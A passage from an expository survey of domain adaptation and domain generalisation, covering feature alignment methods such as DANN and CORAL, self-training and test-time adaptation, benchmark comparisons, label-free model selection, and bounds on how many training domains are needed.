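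$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{adapt}}.$$

The first term is the average loss on labelled source examples. The second needs no target labels, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

### Aligning the features

Domain-adversarial training, or DANN (for domain-adversarial neural network), adds a discriminator $d$. This is a small classifier that receives features and estimates the probability that they came from the source. Its loss is

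$$\mathcal L_{\text{dom}}(g,d)=-\mathbb E_{x\sim P_S}[\log d(g(x))]-\mathbb E_{x\sim P_T}[\log(1-d(g(x)))].$$

Training adjusts $d$ to lower this loss and $g$ to raise it, while $g$ and $h$ together lower the classification loss:

$$\min_{g,h}\ \max_{d}\ \big[\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}(g,h)-\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{dom}}(g,d)\big].$$

Each training step passes some labelled source images and some unlabelled target images through $g$. The source features go on to $h$, and both sets of features go to $d$. A gradient reversal layer between $g$ and $d$ passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by $-\beta$ on the way back. A single update therefore makes $d$ better at recognising the domain and makes the domain harder to recognise from the features $g$ produces. If the alignment succeeds, $d$ is right only half the time. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a benchmark for predicting people's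 aesthetic ratings of images, therefore picks the schedule that keeps $d$'s accuracy near 50%.

In terms of the bound in the previous section, DANN lowers the source error and an estimate of the divergence, but its objective does not include the joint error $\lambda$.

CORAL (correlation alignment) needs no discriminator. It compares the features' means $\mu$ and their covariance matrices $C$, which record how the features vary together. Up to constant factors, the version in most benchmarks penalises

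$$\|\mu_S-\mu_T\|^2+\|C_S-C_T\|_F^2.$$

Two distributions can agree on both and still differ. A feature that is always $-1$ or $1$, with equal probability, has the same mean and variance as a standard bell curve. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such differences because it considers a large family $\mathcal F$ of smooth functions and takes the one whose average differs most between the domains:

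$$\text{MMD}=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big|\mathbb E_{P_S}[f(g(x))]-\mathbb E_{P_T}[f(g(x))]\big|.$$

With a rich enough family, this is zero only if the two feature distributions are identical.

### Why perfect alignment can fail

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which alignment ruins accuracy on an easy problem. The source inputs are spread evenly between $-1$ and 0, with label 1 above $-1/2$ and label 0 below. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below $3/2$ and label 0 above. A classifier that assigns label 1 only to inputs between $-1/2$ and $3/2$ is perfect on both domains.

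Now let $g$ add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the discriminator can do no better than chance, and CORAL and MMD are both zero. But the labels now conflict. The source input $-0.2$ becomes 0.8 and has label 1, while the target input 1.8 also becomes 0.8 and has label 0. The same happens at every point, so whatever $h$ predicts there is wrong in exactly one of the two domains:

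$$e_S(h\circ g)+e_T(h\circ g)=1\quad\text{for every }h.$$

After alignment, a classifier with no source errors gets every target input wrong. The alignment reduces the divergence to 0 but raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. It also violates the covariate shift assumption, which held for the raw inputs because no input occurred in both domains.

The alignment would have worked if $g$ had mapped each target input $x$ to $2-x$. The target would still fill the interval from 0 to 1, but label 1 would lie above one half in both domains. Both versions of $g$ align the features perfectly and allow zero source error, so DANN's objective has the same value for both. Identifying the right one requires target labels or outside knowledge.

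Alignment has a further problem when class frequencies differ. Zhao and colleagues measure the gap between two distributions by the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let $d_{JS}(Y)$ be the distance between the class frequencies of the two domains and $d_{JS}(Z)$ the distance between their feature distributions. If $d_{JS}(Y)\ge d_{JS}(Z)$, then for two classes

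$$e_S(h\circ g)+e_T(h\circ g)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(Y)-d_{JS}(Z)\big)^2.$$

Suppose that half the source patches and a tenth of the target patches contain tumour. With perfectly aligned features, $d_{JS}(Z)=0$ and the two error rates must add up to at least 7%. A simpler argument gives a much higher minimum. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the classifier flags the same share of patches in both. That share must differ from 50% and 10% by a total of at least 40 percentage points, so the error rates add up to at least 40%, and a model that is perfect on the source mislabels at least 40% of the target.

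Aligning features completely is therefore harmful whenever class frequencies differ between the domains, unless the method also corrects for the difference. Alignment can also fail when the frequencies match. In the example with the two intervals, both domains have equal numbers of each label, so the lower bound is zero, yet the errors add up to 1.

Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on pairs of datasets of handwritten digits and house numbers with different digit frequencies. In four such transfers, target accuracy rose quickly, peaked within ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. An experimenter without target labels would not have seen the peak. The decline fits the theory, but it does not prove that class frequencies were the only cause.

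### Training on the model's own predictions

In self-training, a model trained on the source predicts labels for the target inputs, and training continues with these pseudo-labels, often only the most confident ones, as if they were true. Pseudo-Label, the simplest version, recomputes them with every batch. FixMatch takes the label from a lightly altered copy of an image and trains the model to predict the same label for a heavily altered copy. Noisy Student fully trains a "teacher" on labelled data before using it to produce pseudo-labels, trains a "student" with them, and may then repeat the process with the student as teacher.

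The usual justification for self-training is the cluster assumption, which holds that examples of one class form a dense group and that the boundary between classes runs through sparse regions. Self-training can correct the wrong labels in a group if most of its labels are right, but if most are wrong, it makes the model more confident in the error. Pathak and Balasubramanian (2026), in *Source-Free Domain Adaptation by Optimizing Batch-Wise Cosine Similarity*, give the example of a model that learns to label any yellow vehicle a bus.

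Test-time adaptation changes the model while it is in use and no longer needs the source data. It often works through batch normalisation layers, which standardise each feature by its mean and variance and then apply a learned scale and offset. The simplest method, BN-adapt, replaces the means and variances from training with those of the incoming data. TENT also adjusts the scales and offsets to reduce the entropy of the predictions:

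$$H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c.$$

Entropy is low when the model is confident. For two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give an entropy of 0.67, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. Entropy falls by the same amount whether or not the favoured class is correct. A model that assigns every input to the same class with certainty has zero entropy, so some methods, such as SHOT-IM, also reward variety in the predictions across a batch.

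*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) shows that final entropy may be a poor predictor of accuracy. It reports two runs of an entropy-based method on blurred images that differed only in their random seed. One ended with an entropy of 0.247 and an accuracy of 45.1%, and the other with an entropy of 0.241 and an accuracy of 34.6%.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

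In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the WILDS datasets and ran more than 600 experiments. They tuned every method, including ERM, on labelled data from a validation domain separate from both the source and target domains. For the image classification and poverty datasets, they gave all methods the same data augmentation, which randomly alters training images.

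The table shows target performance on three of the datasets. SwAV, in the second-to-last row, first learns features from unlabelled images by grouping altered copies of the same image together, then trains on the source labels.

| Method | Tumours in a new hospital (accuracy, %) | Land use from satellites (worst-region accuracy, %) | Wealth in new countries (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM without augmentation | 70.8 | 33.7 | 0.50 |
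| ERM | 82.0 | 34.8 | 0.49 |
| CORAL | 77.9 | 34.1 | 0.36 |
| DANN | 68.4 | 34.6 | 0.33 |
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7 | 33.7 | – |
| FixMatch | 71.0 | 32.1 | 0.30 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 | 37.8 | 0.42 |
| SwAV | 91.4 | 36.3 | 0.45 |
| ERM with labels for the extra data | – | 58.7 | – |

Augmentation alone raised accuracy on the tumour images by 11 points, more than any method then gained from unlabelled slides. It included random colour changes, which imitate differences in staining. Only Noisy Student and SwAV improved on augmented ERM, and only on the first two tasks. SwAV also cut the standard deviation between runs on the tumour images from 7.4 to 2.0 points. On land use, true labels for the extra images would have added 24 points, while the best method without those labels added 3.

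No method clearly beat ERM on the other five datasets, which cover wildlife photographs, wheat fields, molecules and two kinds of text. Faulty code is unlikely to be the reason, because when Sagawa and colleagues ran the same implementations on a standard benchmark for adapting from photographs to sketches, all of them except CORAL outperformed ERM.

In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when class frequencies shift along with the appearance of the data. They resampled the targets in 14 datasets to change their class frequencies by varying amounts, which gave 560 source-target pairs, and trained more than 30,000 models with 13 methods. When the frequencies changed little or not at all, adaptation was often more accurate than training on source data alone. Under the most severe change, every popular method except Noisy Student tended to be less accurate than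 source-only training. The problem Zhao and colleagues identified for alignment thus extends to self-training and test-time adaptation.

Two corrections recovered much of the lost accuracy. The first balances the classes during training, in both the source and the target, using pseudo-labels for the target. The second estimates the target's class frequencies, as in the previous section, and adjusts the final classifier to match. Together they often added 2 to 10 points under large shifts in class frequencies and changed accuracy by less than half a point when the frequencies were stable. With both corrections, the best methods were FixMatch for images and a variant of DANN for tables. For text, the best method was to train only on the source and adjust the model's outputs for class frequencies.

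Simpler methods are often competitive when the features come from an existing network. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 such methods on 51 real shifts in images, text, tables and brain signals. Two methods that linearly transform the source features to match the target, CORAL and one other, ranked best on average. On brain signals, CORAL raised accuracy from 55% to 62%, close to the 64% of a model trained on target labels. On discussion-forum posts, the other linear method raised accuracy from 59% to 82%. Neither method helped with Amazon reviews.

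Lalou and colleagues also simulated one type of shift at a time. When the classes had changed in appearance, more flexible mappings raised accuracy from 66% to as much as 82%, the same as training on the target data. When only class frequencies had changed, the same mappings lowered accuracy from 85% to about 60% or less. A user who mistakes a change in frequencies for a change in appearance can therefore lose more accuracy than the mappings would have gained if the appearance had changed.

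### Choosing a model without target labels

Every adaptation method has settings to choose, such as $\beta$, the learning rate and the stopping point. In ordinary training, researchers choose them by accuracy on held-back labelled data, but in adaptation they have no labelled target data to hold back. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, checked how 49 conference papers handled this. Official code existed for 35 of them, and in 33 cases the code used target labels to choose models. Six papers named one of three validation methods designed for adaptation without target labels, but the code for five of those six used target labels anyway.

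Selection with target labels (an "oracle") shows the best a method can do. This is useful in research, but a user without labels would not get the same result. Musgrave and colleagues also found that papers rarely re-tuned the older methods they compared against. On the Office-31 benchmark of office objects, papers from 2021 reported leads over DANN of up to 15.7 points on individual tasks. When Musgrave and colleagues tuned all methods equally, still with target labels, the widest lead was 5.6 points. Average accuracy over six tasks was 81.3% for ordinary training on the source, 86.7% for DANN and 88.7% for the best method.

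Label-free substitutes for the oracle are called validators or scorers. Some use source accuracy, sometimes weighted towards examples that resemble the target. Others measure the entropy of the target predictions. Circular validation adapts a model from source to target, uses it to label the target data, adapts back to the source with those labels, and checks whether the final model recovers the true source labels.

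Lalou and colleagues found that the correlation between label-free scores and target accuracy was 0.71 for circular validation, 0.56 for weighted source accuracy and at most 0.06 for entropy. Even with the better scores, a value near 1 could correspond to any accuracy between 50% and 100%. Some methods lost up to 10 points when a label-free score replaced the oracle. These figures are slightly optimistic, because Lalou and colleagues chose the scorer for each method by its average accuracy on the targets.

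More recent work has reduced the loss but not removed it. In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) trained ten methods on brain scans and chest X-rays and saved 150 versions of each model per method. Over seven transfers, the oracle's choice averaged 90.8% and the best existing validator's choice 81.5%. Their procedure, which reached 84.5%, uses each validator to pick one version from each method, averages the predictions of those picks, and selects the version that best matches the average. These figures probably overstate the loss somewhat, because the oracle picked the highest of more than a thousand scores on the same data used to measure its accuracy.

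A few target labels would help, though they could also be used for training. *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (2026) mentions a recent study in which researchers labelled 300 target examples for validation. With 300 examples, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 2.3 points. That is precise enough to detect that adaptation has ruined a model, but often not to rank methods that differ by one or two points.

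### Test-time adaptation on real streams

Choosing settings is even harder when the model adapts as data arrive. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared nine methods under a common protocol in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*. *BoTTA* (2025), a later benchmark for mobile devices, lists three limitations they found: the methods are sensitive to settings, depend on the starting model, and are robust to only some kinds of shift. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) reports the same sensitivity to settings in medical image segmentation. It adds that entropy, the usual substitute for labels, fluctuates too much under shift to guide the choice of settings.

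The order in which data arrive can affect accuracy more than the choice of method. In *ADVMEM*, Alhuwaider, Alfarra and colleagues (2025) extracted more than 220,000 images of tracked objects from videos and added noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions. A network's error rate was 9.4% on clean images and 62.4% on the corrupted ones. When single frames from different videos arrived in random order, TENT reduced the error rate to 46.8% and SHOT-IM to 39.3%. But when the frames of each video arrived one after another, as they would from a camera, SHOT-IM's error rate rose to nearly 95%.

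A batch from a single video shows few objects, so its means and variances reflect those objects as well as the corruption. Standardising by them therefore removes information about the class. SHOT-IM's reward for varied predictions also pushes the model to label images of the same object differently. RoTTA, which stores a balanced set of earlier images, limited the error to about 50% on the ordered frames but was the weakest of the adaptation methods on shuffled ones.

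Continuous adaptation does not always break down. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) tested three methods, including TENT, on 256 batches of corrupted images without resetting the model, and none collapsed. TENT gave the largest average benefit, mostly on the noisiest images. In ordinary use, however, the gains can be small. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) found that test-time adaptation between photographs, product images, clip art and paintings gained only 2 to 3 points, even with oracle selection. When adaptation did harm, the validators did not select the unadapted model.

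### Shifts on which adaptation works

Adaptation is most dependable when the recording process changes but the objects do not. Office-31 contains such a case, with one domain from digital SLR cameras and another from webcams. In tests by Musgrave and colleagues, a model trained on the SLR photographs classified 91.3% of the webcam images correctly without adaptation. All but one of the 29 adaptation methods and variants improved on this, and most exceeded 95%. When the model was adapted from webcam images to Amazon product pictures, 20 of the 29 lowered accuracy, even though oracle selection had given each its best settings. The product pictures differ from webcam images in background and range of objects as well as camera.

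Artificial corruptions resemble a change of sensor because they affect every image in a similar way. *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* (2022) reports that TENT reduced the error rate on images with heavy simulated snow from 21.9% to 13.9%. New means and variances can undo part of such a change without information about classes, provided each batch contains a representative mix of classes. A similar explanation may apply to brain signals, where a linear transformation closed most of the gap.

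Synthetic-to-real transfer is another favourable case. The standard test, VisDA, uses about 152,000 rendered images of 3D models as the source and 55,000 real photographs as the target, with the same 12 classes in both. Designers can render as many correctly labelled source images as they want, and a car has much the same shape in both domains, though its surface looks different. The model can learn from the target photographs what real surfaces and backgrounds look like, while the labelling rule stays the same. Sagawa and colleagues note that methods using unlabelled data have been highly successful on some shifts, but that these methods are usually tested on shifts like this one, or on sketches and digits. Success on these tests is therefore weak evidence that the methods will work in a new hospital or country.

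In all these cases, the user knows something about the shift that the unlabelled data do not contain. In the example by Zhao and colleagues, the alignment that failed moved the target two units to the left. If a faulty sensor had added 2 to every reading, the inputs would have looked the same, but that alignment would have been right for every input.

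## How much can several training domains tell about an unseen one?

Several labelled domains can show how the relation between inputs and labels changes from one domain to another, which a single labelled source cannot. Domain generalisation assumes that a new domain will vary in the same way as those in training. How safe this assumption is depends more on the number of training domains than on the number of examples.

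### Domains as random draws

In *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (2011), Blanchard, Lee and Scott introduced the model in which training and test domains are random draws from one distribution. The learner receives $n$ labelled examples from each of $N$ training domains. A test domain then relates to the training domains as a test example relates to the training examples in ordinary learning.

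Suppose a tumour classifier's error rate varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If we estimate its average error rate over all hospitals from three chosen at random, the standard error is $10/\sqrt3\approx5.8$ points. Testing it on more patches from the same three hospitals would give more precise error rates for those hospitals, but the standard error of 5.8 points would remain. Reducing it to one point would take 100 hospitals.

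Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, prove a guarantee with the same two sample sizes. They study kernel methods, which make predictions by comparing a new input with labelled ones. Under suitable smoothness conditions, the gap between the average loss in training and the expected loss in a new domain is at most about

$$\frac{A}{\sqrt N}+\frac{B}{\sqrt n},$$

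where $A$ and $B$ depend on how complex the classifiers are and $A$ also on the confidence level. Halving the first term takes four times as many domains. Once $n$ is about as large as $N$, further examples from the same domains hardly improve the bound. With 1,000 domains, a learner could keep about 1,000 examples from each and discard the rest at little cost.

For losses between 0 and 1, a more general version of the bound contains the term $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2N)}$. At 95% confidence, this term alone is 0.71 for three domains and 0.12 for a hundred. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound guarantees almost nothing with three domains.

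The classifier in this work also uses the domain's unlabelled examples. In the original cell-sorting task, each domain is a patient, and the classifier must pick out lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. The measurements differ between patients, but lymphocytes have typical features, such as high levels of the molecule CD45. The method multiplies the similarity between two cells by the similarity between their patients' whole collections of cells. A labelled cell therefore has most influence when it resembles the new cell and its patient's cells as a whole resemble the new patient's. If all patients count as equally similar, the method reduces to pooled training. Unlike most adaptation methods, it needs no retraining for a new patient.

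In 2011, Blanchard and colleagues trained the method on 1,000 cells from each of 10 patients and tested it on 25 others. It misclassified 2.29% of cells, compared with 2.32% for pooled training. This difference of three cells in 10,000 is too small to establish a benefit from so few patients.

### Low error on almost every domain

A good average can hide total failure in some domains. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, point out that an average error of 25% could mean no errors in three quarters of the domains and nothing but errors in the rest. They therefore fix a maximum acceptable error $\tau$ and require the classifier to stay within it in all but a small share $\eta$ of domains:

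$$\Pr_{D}\,[\,e_D(h)>\tau\,]\ \le\ \eta,$$

where $e_D(h)$ is the error rate of classifier $h$ in a randomly drawn domain $D$.

Their main assumption is that some classifier $h^*$ in the collection $\mathcal H$ has an error slightly below $\tau-\alpha$ in every domain, for some margin $\alpha$. If $\tau$ is 30% and $\alpha$ is 10 percentage points, for instance, the same classifier must have an error below 20% at every hospital. They also assume that training and test domains come from the same distribution, but assume nothing else about how the domains are related.

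Pooled training can miss such a classifier. Suppose one classifier makes 30% errors in every domain, while another makes none in half the domains and 50% in the other half. The second has the lower average, 25%, so pooled training picks it, although it is no better than guessing in half the domains if there are two equally common classes. Dwork and colleagues instead minimise the highest error in any training domain:

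$$\hat h=\arg\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \max_{i\le N}\ \hat e_{D_i}(h).$$

This is group DRO with each training domain as a group. Because the domains are drawn at random, the guarantee extends beyond mixtures of the training domains.

Since $h^*$ does well in every training domain, the classifier that this rule selects must do so too, provided each domain has enough examples to measure error rates accurately. But it might do so only by fitting peculiarities of the $N$ training domains. How likely this is depends on a quantity called the domain shattering dimension.

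The collection $\mathcal H$ shatters a set of domains if, for every way of dividing the set in two, some classifier has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ in all domains of the first part and above $\tau$ in all domains of the second. With the figures above, $\mathcal H$ shatters hospitals A and B if it contains four kinds of classifier:

- one with an error below 20% at both;
- one with an error above 30% at both;
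- one with an error below 20% at A and above 30% at B;
- one with the reverse.

The domain shattering dimension $G$ is the size of the largest set of domains that $\mathcal H$ shatters. If $\mathcal H$ shatters 20 hospitals, good results at ten of them are compatible with any pattern of success and failure at the other ten.

The proof treats a whole domain as if it were a single example, on which a classifier can pass or fail. A version of the usual argument about samples then limits how often a classifier that passed in all $N$ training domains can fail in new ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of domains where $\hat h$ has an error above $\tau$ is at most of the order of

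$$\frac{G\,(\ln N)^2+\ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

Dwork and colleagues also prove that, in general, no algorithm can manage with far fewer domains than the min-max rule. After adding a few artificial domains to the family, they find a distribution over domains for which the share of failures is at least of the order of $(G+\ln(1/\delta))/N$, up to a constant ceiling. The two results match except for the factor $(\ln N)^2$ and a somewhat stricter error threshold in the second.

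The new dimension is related to an older one. The VC dimension $d$ of $\mathcal H$ is the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible combination, and it determines how many examples a learner needs within one domain. Dwork and colleagues prove that

$$G=O\big(d\,\ln(1/\alpha)\big).$$

If a finite number of examples is enough to learn in a single domain, a finite number of domains is enough here, as long as the margin is not zero.

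The logarithm is unavoidable for some collections. Threshold classifiers on a line have VC dimension 1, because they cannot label two points in every combination. But if the labels in a domain alternate along the line, the error rate rises and falls slightly as the threshold moves. With eight thresholds and three suitably arranged domains, every pattern of success and failure has a matching threshold. The differences in error are small, so this construction works only if $\alpha$ is below about 2.8 points, and each further domain requires roughly halving the margin.

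For a large neural network, the VC dimension is so high that the bound requires far more domains than anyone could collect. The true $G$ may be much smaller, but Dwork and colleagues note that it is generally hard to compute.

### Three or four training domains

A few domains tell us little about an unseen one, even when we don't have to choose among many classifiers. If a classifier fixed before anyone sees the data fails, meaning its error is unacceptable, in a share $\eta$ of all domains, the chance of seeing no failure in $N$ randomly drawn domains is $(1-\eta)^N$. The table gives the share at which this chance falls to 5%. If the classifier succeeds in all $N$ domains, a higher failure rate would be implausible.

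| Domains tested, all without failure | Failure rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

A classifier can therefore succeed at three hospitals and still fail at more than half of all hospitals. We should be even less confident in a classifier chosen because it succeeded at those three.

Standard benchmarks fall in this range. PACS, a common test for image classification, has four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train on three and test on the fourth. Camelyon17 has data from five Dutch hospitals, three of them for training. These domains are also not random samples, so the PACS styles do not represent all image styles, and the Dutch hospitals do not represent the world's hospitals.

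A model trained on three domains may still succeed in a fourth. If no classifier's error rate differs by more than $\alpha$ between any two domains, one domain is enough, because a classifier with an error of at most $\tau-\alpha$ there has an error of at most $\tau$ in all of them. But three domains cannot establish that all others are so similar, so confidence that they are has to come from other knowledge. The random colour changes that raised accuracy at the fifth Camelyon17 hospital, for example, reflect what pathologists know about staining in general.

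### When the right answer depends on the domain

The classifier $h^*$ may not exist. Suppose two hospitals have identical patches but their pathologists give opposite labels to 30% of them. Any single classifier is wrong about each of these patches at one hospital or the other, so its two error rates add up to at least 30% and one of them is at least 15%. More training hospitals would not help, and a classifier could do better only if its input included information about the hospital.

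Zhu and colleagues analyse this situation by adding metadata $M$, any information about the domain that is available both in training and in use. $M$ might be an annotator's age, a description of an image's style, or the distribution of unlabelled inputs in the domain. They compare the lowest error rates that any classifier could achieve with three levels of information:

- $R^*_{\text{pool}}$, if the classifier sees only the input $x$;
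- $R^*_{\text{info}}$, if it sees $x$ and the metadata;
- $R^*_{\text{full}}$, if it sees $x$ and knows the domain completely.

Extra information cannot raise the lowest achievable error, so

$$R^*_{\text{pool}}\ \ge\ R^*_{\text{info}}\ \ge\ R^*_{\text{full}}.$$

They illustrate posterior drift with the sentence "Old people's appearance contains so much lived life". Two of five annotators called it very positive, two somewhat positive and one very negative. A classifier given only the sentence can match at most two of the five, an error of 60%. If the metadata also identified the annotator who disliked the sentence, the classifier could match three, an error of 40%. If the metadata revealed every annotator's response, the classifier could match all five.

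Adaptation from several sources aims at $R^*_{\text{full}}$, while generalisation aims only at $R^*_{\text{info}}$. Blanchard and colleagues prove that their method approaches $R^*_{\text{info}}$, the lowest average error, as the data grow, without assuming anything about how the domains' labelling rules are related. This is possible because the goal is easier, but even the lowest average error may be high.

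*Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) places methods that use the target's distribution of inputs between adaptation and generalisation, and notes that earlier work had not established when they are effective. Part of the answer was already known, since $R^*_{\text{info}}=R^*_{\text{full}}$ whenever the inputs' distribution determines the labelling rule. Blanchard and colleagues constructed such a case, in which each domain's points fill a tilted ellipse whose long axis determines the labels. The learner can find the tilt from unlabelled points, and it learns from the training domains how the labels depend on the tilt.

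At the other extreme, two targets can have the same inputs but opposite labels, as in the impossibility proofs for adaptation. If both targets are equally common and the learner knows only their inputs, even the best possible classifier is wrong half the time on average, although each target has a perfect classifier of its own.

Zhu and colleagues give a minimum for the gain from metadata. Let $\gamma$ be a margin of certainty: given the input and the metadata, the most probable label always leads the second most probable by at least $\gamma$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that, for the same input, two independent draws of the metadata call for different predictions. Then

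$$R^*_{\text{pool}}-R^*_{\text{info}}\ \ge\ \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2}.$$

The pooled classifier makes only one prediction for each input. Whenever the informed classifier's predictions differ between two draws of the metadata, the pooled classifier disagrees with at least one of them, so the two classifiers disagree with probability at least $\varepsilon/2$. Where they disagree, the pooled classifier's accuracy is lower by at least $\gamma$.

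Suppose half the annotators label any given sentence positive with probability 0.9, the other half do so with probability 0.1, and the metadata identify which half each annotator belongs to. Then $\gamma$ is 0.8 and $\varepsilon$ is one half, so the guaranteed gain is 20 points. The actual gain is 40 points, because pooled predictions are wrong half the time and those that use the metadata are wrong a tenth of the time.

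The gain is zero under a condition that Zhu and colleagues call a universal Bayes classifier. A Bayes classifier always chooses the most probable label, and the condition is that this label is the same for a given input in every domain. Covariate shift satisfies the condition because the label probabilities for a given input do not change. It also holds when the probability of "dog" for an image is 90% in one domain and 60% in another, because "dog" is the most probable label in both. Pooled training then loses nothing in principle, which may be one reason it does so well on image benchmarks.

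Metadata can still help a model that is too simple to learn every domain's rule from the inputs alone. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, inputs in the first domain lie between 0 and 2 and change label at 1, while inputs in the second lie between 4 and 6 and change label at 5. A flexible classifier could learn both rules from $x$ alone, but a single threshold misclassifies at least 20% of the data if 60% come from the first domain. Letting the threshold depend on the domain removes these errors.

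The universal Bayes condition concerns the best possible classifier over the whole distribution of domains, and it does not guarantee that pooled training on three domains will find that classifier.

### Experiments with domain-informed training

Zhu and colleagues tested the theory with domain-informed ERM, which is ordinary training with the metadata as an additional input:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\ell\big(f(x_{ij},m_i),\,y_{ij}\big).$$

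Here $m_i$ is the metadata for domain $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of examples in that domain. Pooled training minimises the same average with $f(x_{ij})$ in place of $f(x_{ij},m_i)$. For text, they wrote the metadata into the model's input next to the sentence or review.

| Task | Training domains | Metadata | Pooled accuracy | Domain-informed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences about age | 1,481 annotators | 12 personal details | 49.1% | 90.5% |
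| Star ratings of Amazon reviews | 1,252 reviewers | 20 other reviews by the same person | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| PACS, small DINOv3 image model | 3 styles | Short description of the style | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| PACS, large CLIP image model | 3 styles | Short description of the style | 98.6% | 98.6% |

The 41-point gain on sentiment may not reflect accuracy in unseen domains. The metadata were each annotator's age, race, Hispanic or Latino identity, place of upbringing, current home, region, income, education, employment, living situation, politics and gender. Together, these twelve details may identify one person among 1,481. The test labels came from 878 annotators, and Zhu and colleagues do not state whether these people also labelled training sentences. If many did, the model could have learned their individual habits and used their profiles to predict their labels. The experiment would then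 measure accuracy for familiar annotators on new sentences.

Zhu and colleagues count 59,235 training sentences and 1,419 test sentences. The texts come from *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Díaz, Johnson and colleagues, 2018), which describes 13,781 tweets about age and 338 blog sentences. Each text had four or five annotators, so the larger figures are almost certainly counts of labels. In that case, each training annotator supplied about 40 labels, enough to reveal a tendency to answer positively or negatively.

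Earlier results on the same data add to the doubt. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) used annotator embeddings, lists of numbers that a model learns for each annotator. When the test annotators were new, a BERT language model was 43.9% accurate from the text alone and 37.0% to 40.8% accurate with embeddings. Zhu and colleagues compare their 90.5% with an earlier result of 64.6% for BERT with embeddings, but that figure probably comes from the paper's other test, in which the same annotators supplied training and test labels. Embeddings are less suited to new annotators than profiles are, because the model has not learned an embedding for a new person, so their failure does not imply that profiles would fail too.

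In further tests, Zhu and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained only a small classifier on its features. Adding profiles improved a linear classifier by less than one point and a small neural network by 23 to 30 points. A linear classifier can only shift its scores by a fixed amount for each profile, so most of the gain must come from combining profile and sentence. This would happen if people with different backgrounds read the same sentence differently, or if the network had memorised individuals. Until someone repeats the experiment with annotators who are certain to be new, the 90.5% is weak evidence about unseen domains.

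The Amazon experiment is a cleaner test, because all 1,334 test reviewers were absent from training. For each review, the model also saw 20 others by the same person, without their ratings, and could use the writing style to infer how generously that person rates. Average accuracy rose by 1.2 points. Accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile, a measure of how well the model works for people it handles poorly, rose from 55.1% to 56.4%. The average gain is about as large as the 1.1-point variation between pooled training runs. But small classifiers on fixed features also improved in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.1 points, so the benefit is probably real but small. Writing style seems to reveal only a little about how a person rates products.

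On PACS, a horse is labelled "horse" in any style, so the universal Bayes condition should hold and metadata should help only limited models. The results mostly fit. Descriptions such as "a pencil sketch" added 0.4 to 1.6 points for the smallest image models and at most 0.8 for the largest. The main exception was a medium-sized DINOv3 model, which gained 2.7 points on average, almost entirely because its accuracy on photographs rose from 79.6% to 90.8%. When photographs were the unseen style, the classifier had learned from only three descriptions and had to extrapolate to a fourth. An improvement in that one case is little evidence that it would also handle a fifth style.

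## Can a model be made to use only relations that hold in every domain?

Metadata let a model give different answers in different domains. The opposite strategy is to find the part of the input whose relation to the label is the same in every domain and use only that part. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with photographs of cows and camels. Suppose 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, and 90% of those from another. A model trained on the pooled pictures would use grass as a sign of a cow, because the link is strong in both countries. But the strength of the link differs between them, which is a reason not to rely on it in a third.

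### The causal argument

The reasoning behind this strategy comes from the theory of causation. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, three quantities arise in order, where $\mathcal N(0,v)$ is random noise with mean 0 and variance $v$:

$$x_1=\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad y=x_1+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad x_2=y+\mathcal N(0,1).$$

Here $x_1$ is a cause of the label $y$, and $x_2$ is an effect of it. One training domain has $\sigma^2=10$ and the other $\sigma^2=20$. A regression on $x_1$ alone gives $\hat y=x_1$ in both. A regression on both variables gives

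$$\hat y=\frac{x_1+\sigma^2x_2}{\sigma^2+1},$$

so the weight on $x_2$ is 0.91 in the first domain and 0.95 in the second.

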